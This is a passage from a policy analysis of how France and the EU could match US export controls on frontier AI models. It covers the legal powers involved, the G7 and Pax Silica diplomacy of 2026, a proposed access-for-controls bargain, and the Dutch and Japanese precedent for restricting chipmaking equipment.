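A French list would restrict exports from another EU country only if that country chose to apply it. Under Article 10, once the Commission has published one country's list, another country can require a licence for the same item by telling the exporter that it has a security concern. Germany could do this if Mistral tried to sell the weights through a German subsidiary, but if it did nothing, the sale could go ahead. France can require a licence for sending weights to Germany when it knows they are going on to China without further processing on the way. Otherwise, a private sale within the EU would not need a licence.

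Seven member states, including France, have adopted lists of this kind for emerging technologies, according to Hogan Lovells. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) names only Spain, the Netherlands and Finland as contributors to the July 2026 collection. France may be missing because the EU has since added many of the quantum and chip items to its common list.

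### Weights that anyone can download

Annex I does not control most software "in the public domain", which means software that people can pass on with no restrictions other than copyright conditions. Under Large 4's licence, anyone can download the weights, but companies must pay to offer the model as a service. Mistral would argue, probably correctly, that the payment requirement is an ordinary copyright condition.

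The exemption normally applies to national lists too, but Lester notes that a national entry can state otherwise. France could therefore write an entry that covers a model even if the developer plans to give it away.

The ministry would have to act before the release. Until Mistral uploads the weights, they are not in the public domain, and uploading them makes them available outside the EU, so France could call the upload an export. The Dutch government took a similar view in 2012, when it told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish his research on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. He applied under protest and got the licence. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

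After publication there is nothing left to license, so a letter about one Chinese customer would achieve nothing.

| How the company would get the model | French powers now | With a French entry for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | Catch-all letter, on firm ground only for missiles and weapons of mass destruction | Licence required, which France can refuse |
| Open weights before release | None that is clear | Licence, if the entry overrides the public-domain exemption |
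| Open weights after release | None | None |
| Hosted access | Probably none, except for technical help with certain weapons | Still doubtful, because using a model may not count as exporting it |

### Who decides

Mistral would apply for its licence to the Service des biens à double usage, an office of the French economy ministry. The Direction générale des entreprises' *Les exportations des biens à double usage de la France* (2025), a report to the French parliament, describes a commission that examines the applications. Its members include the foreign, defence and economy ministries, the atomic energy commission and the secretariat for defence and national security. Military and diplomatic interests would therefore be well represented, but the office handling the application belongs to a ministry whose full title in that report includes "industrial and digital sovereignty", and Mistral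 is about the best example of digital sovereignty that France has.

The Commission cannot grant or refuse the licence. Other governments can ask France to refuse it if the sale might harm their essential security interests. France then has to consult them for up to ten working days, but it can still approve the sale. It also has to check whether another member state has already refused a licence for an essentially identical sale.

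Another member state can veto a French export licence only if the item is in that state when the company applies to export it to a country such as China. That state has ten working days to object, and its objection binds France. Lawmakers presumably had physical goods in mind, such as machines in warehouses, but if Mistral kept the weights in a data centre in Sweden, the Swedish government could claim the same right. Mistral could avoid this by exporting a copy from France, and it is unclear where a file with several copies would be "located".

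This division of work reflects the EU treaties, which give trade policy to the Union and leave national security solely to each member state. Export controls concern both. The Commission cannot make France refuse a sale for security reasons, but a French law on hosted access might be open to legal challenge. The European Parliament and Council note that cross-border technical assistance falls under Union competence, so Mistral could argue that only the EU may regulate such services, unless Paris can justify the law on security grounds.

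The Commission maintains the EU's common list, but can add items only to match commitments that member states have accepted in international bodies. Most of the chip and computing entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members must agree unanimously. Russia is a member and has used its veto to block updates since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as Hogan Lovells explains.

The EU got around this in 2025. The Commission had proposed in a January 2024 policy paper that the common list should include items whose approval had stalled in the international bodies. On 23 May 2025 the member states told it they had all accepted "further commitments in order to control additional items". The Commission treated this as enough basis for *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which replaced the whole list. The additions included quantum computers and chipmaking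 equipment that several countries already controlled on their own. The Commission used such commitments again in the 2026 update.

AI models could join the list in the same way, without Russia's consent. But every EU government would have to accept the commitment, and the Council or the European Parliament could still object during a two-month review. The 2025 list took effect on 15 November, 22 months after the policy paper, even though officials had already agreed on technical definitions for many of the items. They have no agreed definition of a dangerous AI model. If Washington wanted a control within months, it would have to ask Paris for a national list first and hope that others followed.

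### Why the AI Act would not help

The EU AI Act of 2024, which applies in France, covers powerful AI models, but it is poorly suited to matching a US control because it governs what developers may put on the market inside the EU and does not license exports.

Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Large 4 probably took around 2×10^25 operations, so it should be above the threshold. Free, open models are exempt from some of the documentation rules, unless they pose systemic risk.

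If a developer fails to deal with a serious risk, the Commission can ultimately restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. Withdrawal would cut off a hospital in Lyon but would not stop Mistral from selling the model in Shanghai. The Act also exempts systems exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

The developer's safety tests could be useful to export officials because they might show how much a model helps with cyberattacks, which the French licensing office would otherwise have to find out for itself. However, confidentiality rules limit how freely the Commission could share the results.

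The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May, which the Council of the EU (2026) then confirmed. According to a guide by the Japanese company Timewell, the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The guide still lists 10^25 operations as the threshold for systemic risk. The postponement therefore gives little relief to Mistral as a developer of large models, because its duties in that role began in August 2025.

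Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories promise to guard their most capable models against theft, but the promise doesn't cover models weaker than one anybody can download, which would exempt Mistral for now. They make no promise about which foreign customers they will serve.

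### What Britain and Japan could do

Britain could act more easily than France in one respect. In 2022 it added China to the countries covered by its own catch-all for military uses, so a British minister wouldn't need to rely on the 1989 declaration. Britain can also now change its control list without the EU. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2024/04* (2024) announced amendments to the British rules on 12 March 2024 that took effect on 1 April. An entry for model weights could follow the same procedure. Hosted access would raise much the same question as in France, because British controls are also built around the transfer of software and technology.

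Japan licenses exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. The government can add technologies to the controlled list by order and require a company to get a licence for an unlisted item. Timewell notes that Japan has also been revising its catch-all rules. Neither country would have to persuade 26 other governments before changing its main list, though both would have the same trouble controlling published weights.

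### Whether the obstacle is law or politics

EU law greatly limits France's power to restrict hosted access, so a minister who didn't want to restrain Mistral could reasonably cite it to Washington. The same argument would be weak for closed weights, because a minister can create a licence requirement in about a month, as happened with the 2024 order. The law on open weights is uncertain, but France could at least try to control their release. It has not tried, probably for political and commercial reasons more than legal ones.

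The June 2026 order made this kind of cooperation harder to defend in France. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that politicians from Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, to Jordan Bardella on the far right joined calls for European control over AI. Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The Commission warned that US controls should not discriminate, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). A minister who blocked a Mistral sale at Washington's request would have to explain why France was enforcing a policy that had just cut off French companies.

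China could also retaliate. In July 2026 the EU included 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong in a sanctions package against Russia. China responded by banning exports of dual-use items to 14 European organisations, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026). *商务部公告2026年第30号 公布将14家欧盟实体列入出口管制管控名单* (2026), the list from China's Ministry of Commerce, includes the German arms maker Rheinmetall and three French organisations, one of them the semiconductor laboratory III-V Lab. French exporters have a lot to lose, since China is the largest destination for individual EU dual-use licences, accounting for €9.6 billion, or 36% of their total value, in 2024.

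A catch-all letter would carry less of this risk than sanctions or a new national list. France would not have to publish it, and the regulation lets a government withhold details that are too sensitive to share with other member states. Mistral would lose one customer, and Beijing might never learn why. But a letter works only for weights that Mistral hasn't published, and its legal basis is firm only if the customer is connected to missiles or weapons of mass destruction.

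## Attempts to build a coalition in 2026: the G7 trusted-partner proposal and Pax Silica

France hosted the G7 summit at Evian-les-Bains in mid-June 2026, a few days after the United States had cut all foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models. Allied delegations asked for an exemption at the summit. Later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, and in November ten governments signed a second Pax Silica declaration, on protecting sensitive technology. None of this requires allies to restrict models such as Mistral's or the United States to keep supplying its allies.

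### What each side wanted at Evian

The European Commission had already objected on 14 June that the US controls should not discriminate, Euronews reported. Taken literally, the Commission was demanding less than access, because Washington could still switch off a dangerous model if it did so for Americans too.

At the opening dinner, several delegates proposed instead that a limited number of "trusted partners" get access to American frontier models despite the ban. They put this to the Americans, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had sent the order. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources for this account, one of whom said that a partner could be a country or a company.

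Approving companies as trusted partners is safer for the United States and easier to run than approving countries. If France were the partner, anyone in France could use the model, and the developer would have to work out who was in France, which Anthropic could not do in June. If the partner were a French bank, Anthropic would be dealing with a customer it had vetted, and the US government could approve the bank without asking the French government for anything. But approving companies gives the French government no guarantee of access, and no reason to change its own export law in return.

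President Macron met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, one to one. Sunniva Rose's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Europe needs to catch up on technology, which is more a demand on Europe than on Washington.

The most extensive proposal came from the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who jointly called at a working lunch for a US-led international coalition with binding rules and safety standards for frontier AI. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says they wanted the rules to cover structured access to advanced models, chip trade controls that shut out adversaries, and cooperation on risks such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The companies would gain because the rules would bind their competitors and agreed access would protect their foreign sales from another order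 like the one in June. Still, theirs was the only proposal at Evian known to have combined access with controls.

The US doesn't seem to have offered much. According to RUSI, the leaders did not discuss the order when they met President Trump and the AI companies, and the meeting ended without a conclusive result. This fits the account of the dinner if delegates raised the matter only on the margins. After meeting the companies, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a threat to national security. The White House and Anthropic were also working on a framework for judging how serious a flaw in a model is. Allies would have to share that judgement if the US wanted them to copy a restriction, but only the White House and Anthropic were working on the framework.

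The diplomats had warned that no statement on trusted partners would follow. The leaders did issue a joint statement on economic growth on 17 June, summarised in the San Diego Sun's *G7 leaders call for resilient global growth*. They promised to cooperate on reducing excessive dependencies and on the risks of technology leaking to others. They also called on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions, but that passage was about energy and other commodities, so it is hard to apply to Fable 5.

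### Trusted partners without a treaty

Nine days after the summit, Lutnick gave a list of "trusted partners" access to Mythos 5, but every institution on it was American. He lifted the controls on 30 June, which left the allies with no ban to seek exemption from and removed the immediate purpose of their proposal. No public list of trusted countries appears to have followed. Some weeks later, the German Marshall Fund wrote that there was still no transatlantic forum for such disputes.

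Foreign organisations have instead had to rely on Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos to selected defenders. Anthropic announced on 2 June that it was widening access, to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The article reported at the start of July that the company and the administration were continuing with the programme. The expansion was still a plan, however, and according to Rose, Rinke and Payne, no European bank had Mythos in mid-June.

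The EU's experience shows that an agreement with an AI company does not guarantee prompt access to its model. The German Marshall Fund reports that in early June the EU negotiated an agreement for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, to get Mythos. On 1 July a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about getting the model. Meanwhile, the Commission was using GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work.

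Glasswing may provide most of what a hospital or a power company needs, since its purpose is to find and repair flaws before someone exploits them. But it is a weak guarantee of access, because Anthropic chooses the members and Commerce can withdraw their access whenever it thinks fit, as Axios points out. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse those denied access have. None of these questions has a public answer for a foreign member of Glasswing.

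Allied governments reacted differently to the order. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in the process so that countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". His proposal is close to an offer to match US controls. The EU sent a delegation to Washington to plan a dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, but Regnier added that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

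Others looked for alternatives. RUSI mentions a British coalition, including the defence companies BAE Systems and Thales UK, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American data company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision. Some of these decisions must have taken months to prepare, so the order can't have caused them all, but it did make them easier to defend. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian lab Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American AI where they could and "build around what we can't".

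By autumn, some of the debate had shifted to unreleased models. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026) urged Canada and the EU to use their Montreal summit to jointly demand information about these models, because the most capable models are often unreleased. A promise of equal access to products on sale would not cover them. Allies would need to know what the models can do early enough to prepare.

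### The December 2025 declaration

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025, before the dispute over Anthropic. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* lists seven signatories at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates also took part, though the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts them as members of the original alliance. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories.

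Most of the declaration is about minerals, chips, energy and data centres, but the signatories also list "frontier foundation models" among the technologies they want to work on together, and two other passages bear directly on export controls. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* contains the full text.

The governments wrote that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of technology shaping the AI economy. They also wrote that they "understand the importance of coordinating the enforcement" of their respective policies in order to protect sensitive technology from countries or entities of concern.

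Signatories can endeavour to do something and fail, and they can understand the importance of coordination without agreeing to coordinate. The second passage also refers to each country's existing policies, so a signatory with no licence requirement for AI models has nothing to enforce, and the declaration does not ask it to introduce one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in March that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements so far, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the European Commission has called the declaration a political statement without legal force.

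The June order was the first serious test of the passage on access. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel had all signed six months earlier, and all six lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same evening as everyone else. Washington had made no legal promise that would have prevented this. But no report suggests that Japan got any advance warning as a founding member of Pax Silica, and if it did not, the phrase "trusted partner" meant very little in practice. CEPA's *Pax Silica Can It Stop China* also questioned the whole design, describing the membership criteria as unclear and the commitments as vague.

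The Lithuanian government's website carries a softer version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, without the original's praise of President Trump. This version refers to "cooperation on the enforcement" of the signatories' policies instead of coordinating it, and omits the reference to countries or entities of concern. The signatories want to reduce "excessive" dependencies, where the original has "coercive" ones. The sentence on access is the same in both. It isn't clear which version the EU signed, although the softer one would suit a Commission that has to speak for 27 governments with different views of China.

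### How the EU came to sign, and why France objected

*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), which the European Commission published on 25 June, discusses secure chip supply chains, better coordination among trusted allies and new opportunities for European business, but does not mention export restrictions. Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, dates the EU's accession to 23 June, at the opening of a summit in Washington where Germany, the Netherlands and Greece also joined. Europeans still had no access to either Anthropic model on both dates.

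The member states' ambassadors had authorised the signature in early June, without a debate in the European Parliament, according to Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026). Some EU countries had already joined on their own, and the Commission argued that signing as a bloc was better than signing separately. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands strongly supported it.

France was the most outspoken sceptic of Pax Silica. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that French officials described it as an attempt to "colonise" Europe and said it contradicted the EU's own programme for technological sovereignty, though Paris denied that it alone had held up the Commission's mandate. NTD's *EU Set to Join US-Led 'Pax Silica' Initiative to Counter China* reports that France and several other states also had more practical concerns about who would govern the initiative, how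 it would relate to the G7, and whether joining would limit the EU's freedom to decide on export controls and foreign investment screening.

The colonisation charge seems exaggerated because the declaration is non-binding, but such declarations can lead to firmer commitments, and France would then be arguing from inside an organisation whose chair and agenda Washington had chosen. The Commission's answer is that Europe doesn't make enough advanced chips to act alone, so it should help write the rules. This argument is persuasive for chips but less so for AI models, where Europe has its own supplier and the rules have not yet been written.

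France does not appear to have signed in its own name. The EU's signature covers France politically, but the French government would still decide on export licences for Mistral's models.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Some reports count only nine partners because they exclude the United States. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, names the nine as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Neither France nor the EU signed.

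The governments agreed on a common way to identify "sensitive technologies". According to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the term includes goods, software and knowledge that could give hostile actors a significant military or intelligence advantage through theft, illicit transfer or acquisition. The weights of a model like Mythos 5 would easily fit that description. Remote access to such a model is harder to classify, as it is in export law generally.

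What the signatories promised to do about such technology is much less definite. They called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect it, and for mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies. They also proposed five working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and security hubs
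- security and resilience

The last group would be the natural place to discuss model weights, but nobody has published a timetable for it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, so a South Korean lab could have exported a model under the same rules on 16 November as on 14 November.

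The declaration may still be useful, because officials who have agreed on what counts as sensitive will find it easier to agree on a control list later, and a working group gives them a reason to keep meeting. It was also a diplomatic signal. The governments did not name China, but Jiji Press, in *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026), treats the text as a message to Beijing because Washington released it four days before a US-China summit. China, which promotes its own international AI organisation, replied that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles.

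According to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026), EU governments thought beforehand that the definitions were vague, feared for their regulatory autonomy, and disliked the word "superintelligence". An executive order that Trump signed on 29 September defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever the term "artificial intelligence" already covers, and his administration has pressed other governments to adopt the new name. Researchers normally use the word for AI that is smarter than humans in all areas. Bello objects that if every AI system is a superintelligence, the word can no longer mark the point at which a model needs closer checks. Any export control needs such a threshold. Under the order's definition, an agreement to protect "superintelligence" would cover simple systems such as spam filters as well as Mythos.

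*美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》，美方试图借此减少对华供应链依赖* (2026), a machine-written item on the Chinese financial site 金融界, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were expected to sign later the same week. This is weak evidence, and Bureaucracy Times still listed ten signatories in the version of its article published on 3 December.

| | On access | On restricting technology | France |
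|---|---|---|---|
| Evian proposal, June 2026 | Exemption for some countries or companies | Nothing known | Host of the summit |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Signatories will "endeavor" to provide it | Coordinate enforcement of existing policies | Covered only by the EU's signature |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Mutually beneficial access | Stronger enforcement of national policies | Did not sign |

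Pax Silica has grown quickly partly because signing requires so little of its members. For controls on models, the number of members matters less than whether the countries with capable labs belong. France, which has the best lab outside the United States and China, has not joined.

### What a real agreement would exchange

To change anyone's behaviour, an agreement would have to give each side something it can't get alone. Washington wants allied labs to follow the same sales restrictions as American labs, while allied governments want assurance that their banks, hospitals and armed forces won't suddenly lose access to a model. The obvious bargain is for Washington to guarantee that access in return for allies applying the restrictions.

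| The United States would give | France would give |
|---|---|
| Access for vetted French organisations on the same terms as American ones | A licence requirement for French models of comparable capability |
| Notice before any restriction that affects them | Security standards and inspections for French sites that hold American weights |
| Test results on American models, including some before release | Test results on Mistral's models before release |

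If the agreement had been in force on 12 June, US officials would have passed Amazon's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards to the British and French governments, in confidence, on the day they received it. Those governments' own testers would then have tried the technique on Fable 5 and other models. Commerce could still have suspended Fable 5 at once, but it would have had to suspend it for American users too, because the agreement would have forbidden it to treat vetted allies worse than Americans. Each organisation in Glasswing would have kept access to Mythos 5, wherever it was based, unless there was evidence against that organisation.

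The testers would probably have found within a few days that other models could reproduce the same exploit, as Anthropic later found. France would then have had its own grounds to ask Washington to lift the suspension. If the testers had found something worse, France would have had grounds to restrict any French model with the same weakness, and a French minister could have defended the decision without citing an American request.

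France needs a security reason of its own before it can control a model, and shared testing could provide one. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American models before release. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to evaluate models and request access to them, but RUSI notes that labs are reluctant to be open with it because it is also their regulator. A separate technical body without the power to impose fines might get more cooperation.

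A requirement to give two weeks' notice of a shutdown would need an exception for emergencies, because an attacker could use the model during those two weeks. In such cases, the notice could go only to governments, perhaps just a few hours before the shutdown.

France would find it harder to deliver its side of the bargain, because its present powers barely cover hosted access and Mistral would fight any control on publishing weights. A first agreement might therefore cover only closed weights and the private, less restricted versions of models that Mistral gives to selected partners, so Washington would, at least formally, receive less than it gave.

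### Why both sides might want it

The German Marshall Fund argues that no export control on frontier AI will be credible without countries such as Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. It also thinks existing international regimes are too slow for AI, and proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over export controls before they do damage.

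The US government also has a commercial reason to be reliable. Its American AI Exports Program assembles packages of American chips, models and software for foreign buyers. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) discusses it alongside the administration's "somewhat erratic" use of export controls. A foreign government will pay more for an American system if it has reason to think the system will still work next year.

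Timing is perhaps the best argument. Governments find it easier to agree on a rule before they know whom it will hurt, and a French promise to license any model that matches a restricted American one would barely affect Mistral while it trails the best downloadable Chinese models.

But the same fact weakens France's bargaining position. A French control that doesn't burden Mistral wouldn't keep anything from an adversary either, so Washington has little reason to offer anything in return for it now. France can offer only a commitment about future models. Washington would give less weight to a promise of that kind, as France would to the American promise of access.

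### Whether anyone should believe the promise

A sceptic in Paris could say that no American promise of access is worth a licence requirement, because the United States will break the promise when it matters. The June order supports this view, and so does American law. A president can usually leave a predecessor's executive agreement. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary court review of government agencies, so a French hospital would struggle to enforce the promise. Companies can't guarantee access either. Microsoft has promised to go to court if a government orders it to suspend service in Europe, but it would have to obey the order while the case went on.

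Europe has faced this problem before, with satellite navigation. The US armed forces run GPS, and until May 2000 they deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate. President Clinton then ended the practice, which reduced the error for civilian users worldwide from up to about 100 metres to about 20, free of charge. A US president could still have withdrawn the improved signal, and in March 2002 EU governments approved the development of their own system, Galileo. President Chirac of France had warned that without it Europe would become a vassal, first in science and technology and then in its economy.

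Galileo began its first services in December 2016, years behind schedule, and cost around €10 billion up to 2020. Even so, few people in Europe now regard it as a mistake. By this argument, Europe should put its money into Mistral rather than into negotiations.

But Europe never stopped using GPS. In June 2004 it signed an agreement with the United States that made the civilian signals of GPS and Galileo compatible, and it changed the design of its own signals so that American forces could jam them in a war zone without disrupting GPS's military signal. Europe accepted alignment in exchange for access, and it got good terms because it was clearly going to build Galileo anyway. In 2007 the US government announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have the feature for degrading the civilian signal, which made any promise not to degrade it much easier to believe.

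The closest equivalent for AI would be to keep a copy of an American model's weights in a secure European data centre. The host country could then keep running the model if Washington cut off the service. The US Commerce Department could still threaten the operator with penalties. Each extra site also increases the risk of theft, so American officials would want strict security in return.

Britain helped pay for the EU's Galileo satellite navigation system but lost access to its encrypted signal for governments when it left the EU. European promises of access can therefore raise doubts about credibility, as American ones do, and a Polish or British customer of Mistral might reasonably ask the French government for a guarantee too.

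The comparison has its limits. A navigation satellite works for more than a decade, while a model can fall well behind within a year, so a European alternative in AI needs repeated funding. However, a downloaded model keeps working whatever its maker's government decides. An AI company can also shut out a single customer, whereas GPS sends the same civilian signal to everyone and is hard to withhold from one country except by jamming it locally.

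A government's promise has some value even if the government will only probably keep it. Suppose a European hospital group thinks there is a 20% chance each year of losing its American model without warning, which would cost it 100. Keeping a weaker model ready as a fallback costs 5 a year and would reduce that loss to 40. A partly credible agreement would cut the yearly risk to 10%.

| Expected cost per year | No fallback | Fallback kept ready |
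|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20 | 13 |
| Partly credible agreement | 10 | 9 |

The agreement is worth 4 a year (13 minus 9) to a hospital group with a fallback. If enough customers are in that position, France has a reason to make a small concession in return for a promise it doesn't fully trust. If the promise reduced the risk only from 20% to 18%, it would be worth 0.8, and the sceptic would be nearly right.

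The table also shows why Mistral might dislike such an agreement. Keeping a fallback saves the hospital group 7 a year without the agreement but only 1 with it, so a busy manager might well stop paying for a second model. If many customers did the same, Mistral would have less money for its next model, and Europe would be less prepared if the promise failed. France would be wise to insist that nothing in the agreement limits public support for a European fallback.

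Advance notice alone could be worth nearly as much as a guarantee. Suppose Washington remains free to cut off access, so the risk stays at 20%, but always gives vetted customers two weeks' notice. If this allows the hospital group to switch in an orderly way and reduces the damage from 40 to 25, the group's expected cost falls from 13 a year without any agreement to 10. A promise of notice is also easier for a president to keep, because it only delays his decision, and the allies would know the same day if he broke it.

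## Chipmaking equipment: how the Netherlands and Japan came to match US controls

The closest precedent for what Washington might ask of France is in chipmaking equipment. Between 2019 and 2024 the Netherlands and Japan restricted which machines their companies could sell to China, largely because the United States asked them to. They acted slowly and under their own laws, and kept some business that American companies had already lost. By December 2026 Congress was close to passing a bill that would force them to go further.

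Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with lithography machines, which project light through a pattern. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use it. ASML also makes most of the previous generation, called immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and Japan's Nikon makes the rest. Factories also need machines to deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material. These come mainly from Tokyo Electron in Japan and from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. The Dutch, Japanese and US governments could therefore cut off most of the world's supply of advanced tools if they agreed to.

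### From one lapsed licence to two new rules

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. The first Trump administration lobbied against the sale and showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte intelligence about it when he visited Washington in July 2019. The licence had expired a few weeks earlier, and the Dutch government did not renew it. The government needed no new law to block the sale, because EUV machines were already on the Wassenaar Arrangement's common control list and therefore on the EU's. ASML has still never shipped an EUV machine to China, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

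The United States went much further on 7 October 2022. BIS required licences for American tools going to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. It also barred Americans from helping those factories without a licence, even when the equipment was foreign. American engineers left some Chinese factories within days, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could carry on.

Washington had talked to the Netherlands and Japan but acted before either had agreed. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes them as dragged unwillingly into the conflict. That is probably fair, but going first helped the Biden administration because it could ask allies to accept losses that American companies were already bearing.

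The three governments reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023. They published no text and at first would barely confirm that it existed. Rutte said the subject was so sensitive that his government would say very little about it. The secrecy let each ally present the resulting rules as its own decision.

| In force | Government | What it restricted | How it explained this at home |
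|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | One EUV licence, not renewed | Gave almost no public explanation |
| October 2022 | United States | Tools and American help for advanced Chinese factories | China's military and human rights abuses |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 kinds of tool | Preventing military use, with no particular country in mind |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Newer immersion machines and some deposition tools | National security, without naming China |
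| September 2024 | Netherlands | Two older immersion machines | Security, with ASML applying to The Hague instead of Washington |

Japan restricted more kinds of equipment than the Netherlands because its companies make more kinds. Its industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said the effect on Japanese companies would be limited. Exporters could use simpler bulk licences for 42 friendly countries and territories, but needed individual licences for all others, including China.

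In March 2023, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave parliament three reasons for the controls: keeping Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoiding long-term strategic dependence and preserving the Netherlands' technological lead. Only the first is a classic reason for export controls, but the other two probably helped win support in a country whose most valuable company stood to lose sales. The legal basis was the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which lets member states, including France, make their own national control lists.

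Neither the Netherlands nor Japan copied the American rules in full. They controlled listed goods and decided on licences case by case, but they did not bar their citizens from working for advanced Chinese factories. The Cairo Review reports that both have kept resisting such restrictions on their citizens, as well as controls based on how the buyer will use a tool.

### Why The Hague took over an American control

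A foreign product bound for China normally falls under US law only if controlled American content makes up more than a quarter of its value. In October 2023 BIS claimed jurisdiction over two older types of ASML machine if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. ASML then needed US permission to export those machines from the Netherlands.

However, the BIS rule exempted a machine from this claim if the exporting country had put it on its own control list. The Netherlands did so in September 2024, and ASML could then apply to the Dutch government for its licences. The company said the change would harmonise licensing.

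The Dutch decision had elements of both voluntary cooperation and coercion. Washington had already restricted the machines, so the Dutch government could not free ASML to sell them. It could only decide which government would handle the export licence applications, and it chose to handle them itself. A Dutch official might be more willing than an American one to approve a sale to a factory making chips for washing machines.

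### The reward: License Exception IEC

On 6 September 2024, BIS created a more attractive incentive for countries to match US controls. It imposed worldwide licence requirements on quantum computers, some newer chipmaking tools, and equipment for printing metal parts, with an exception for countries that have similar controls, called License Exception Implemented Export Controls, or IEC (Arnold & Porter, *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items*, 2024).

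An American company selling a controlled quantum component to a laboratory in Tokyo can normally ship it without a licence if Japan has an equivalent control on that component; otherwise, the company has to apply for one. This licence exception also covers shipments among qualifying countries, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS implements new controls on additive manufacturing*, so the laboratory could send the component on to a partner in another qualifying country.

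The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a table showing which countries qualify for a license exception on which items. Its *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) records that BIS added Denmark, Finland and Japan for some items on 17 September. A country can therefore earn easier access to one technology without promising to follow US policy on everything else. Covington's *US implements plurilateral export controls framework and additional controls* (2024) notes that the framework is for controls that allies adopt outside the formal multilateral regimes, so Russia can't use its veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement to block them.

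The January 2025 rule on model weights, by contrast, did not require the favoured countries to control their own labs' models.

The Netherlands and Japan acted in 2023, before License Exception IEC existed, and the exception does not cover ASML's immersion machines, so it can't explain why they acted. It is better evidence of what BIS had learned, by the time it created the exception, about making cooperation worthwhile for allies.

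### The threat: claiming jurisdiction over foreign machines

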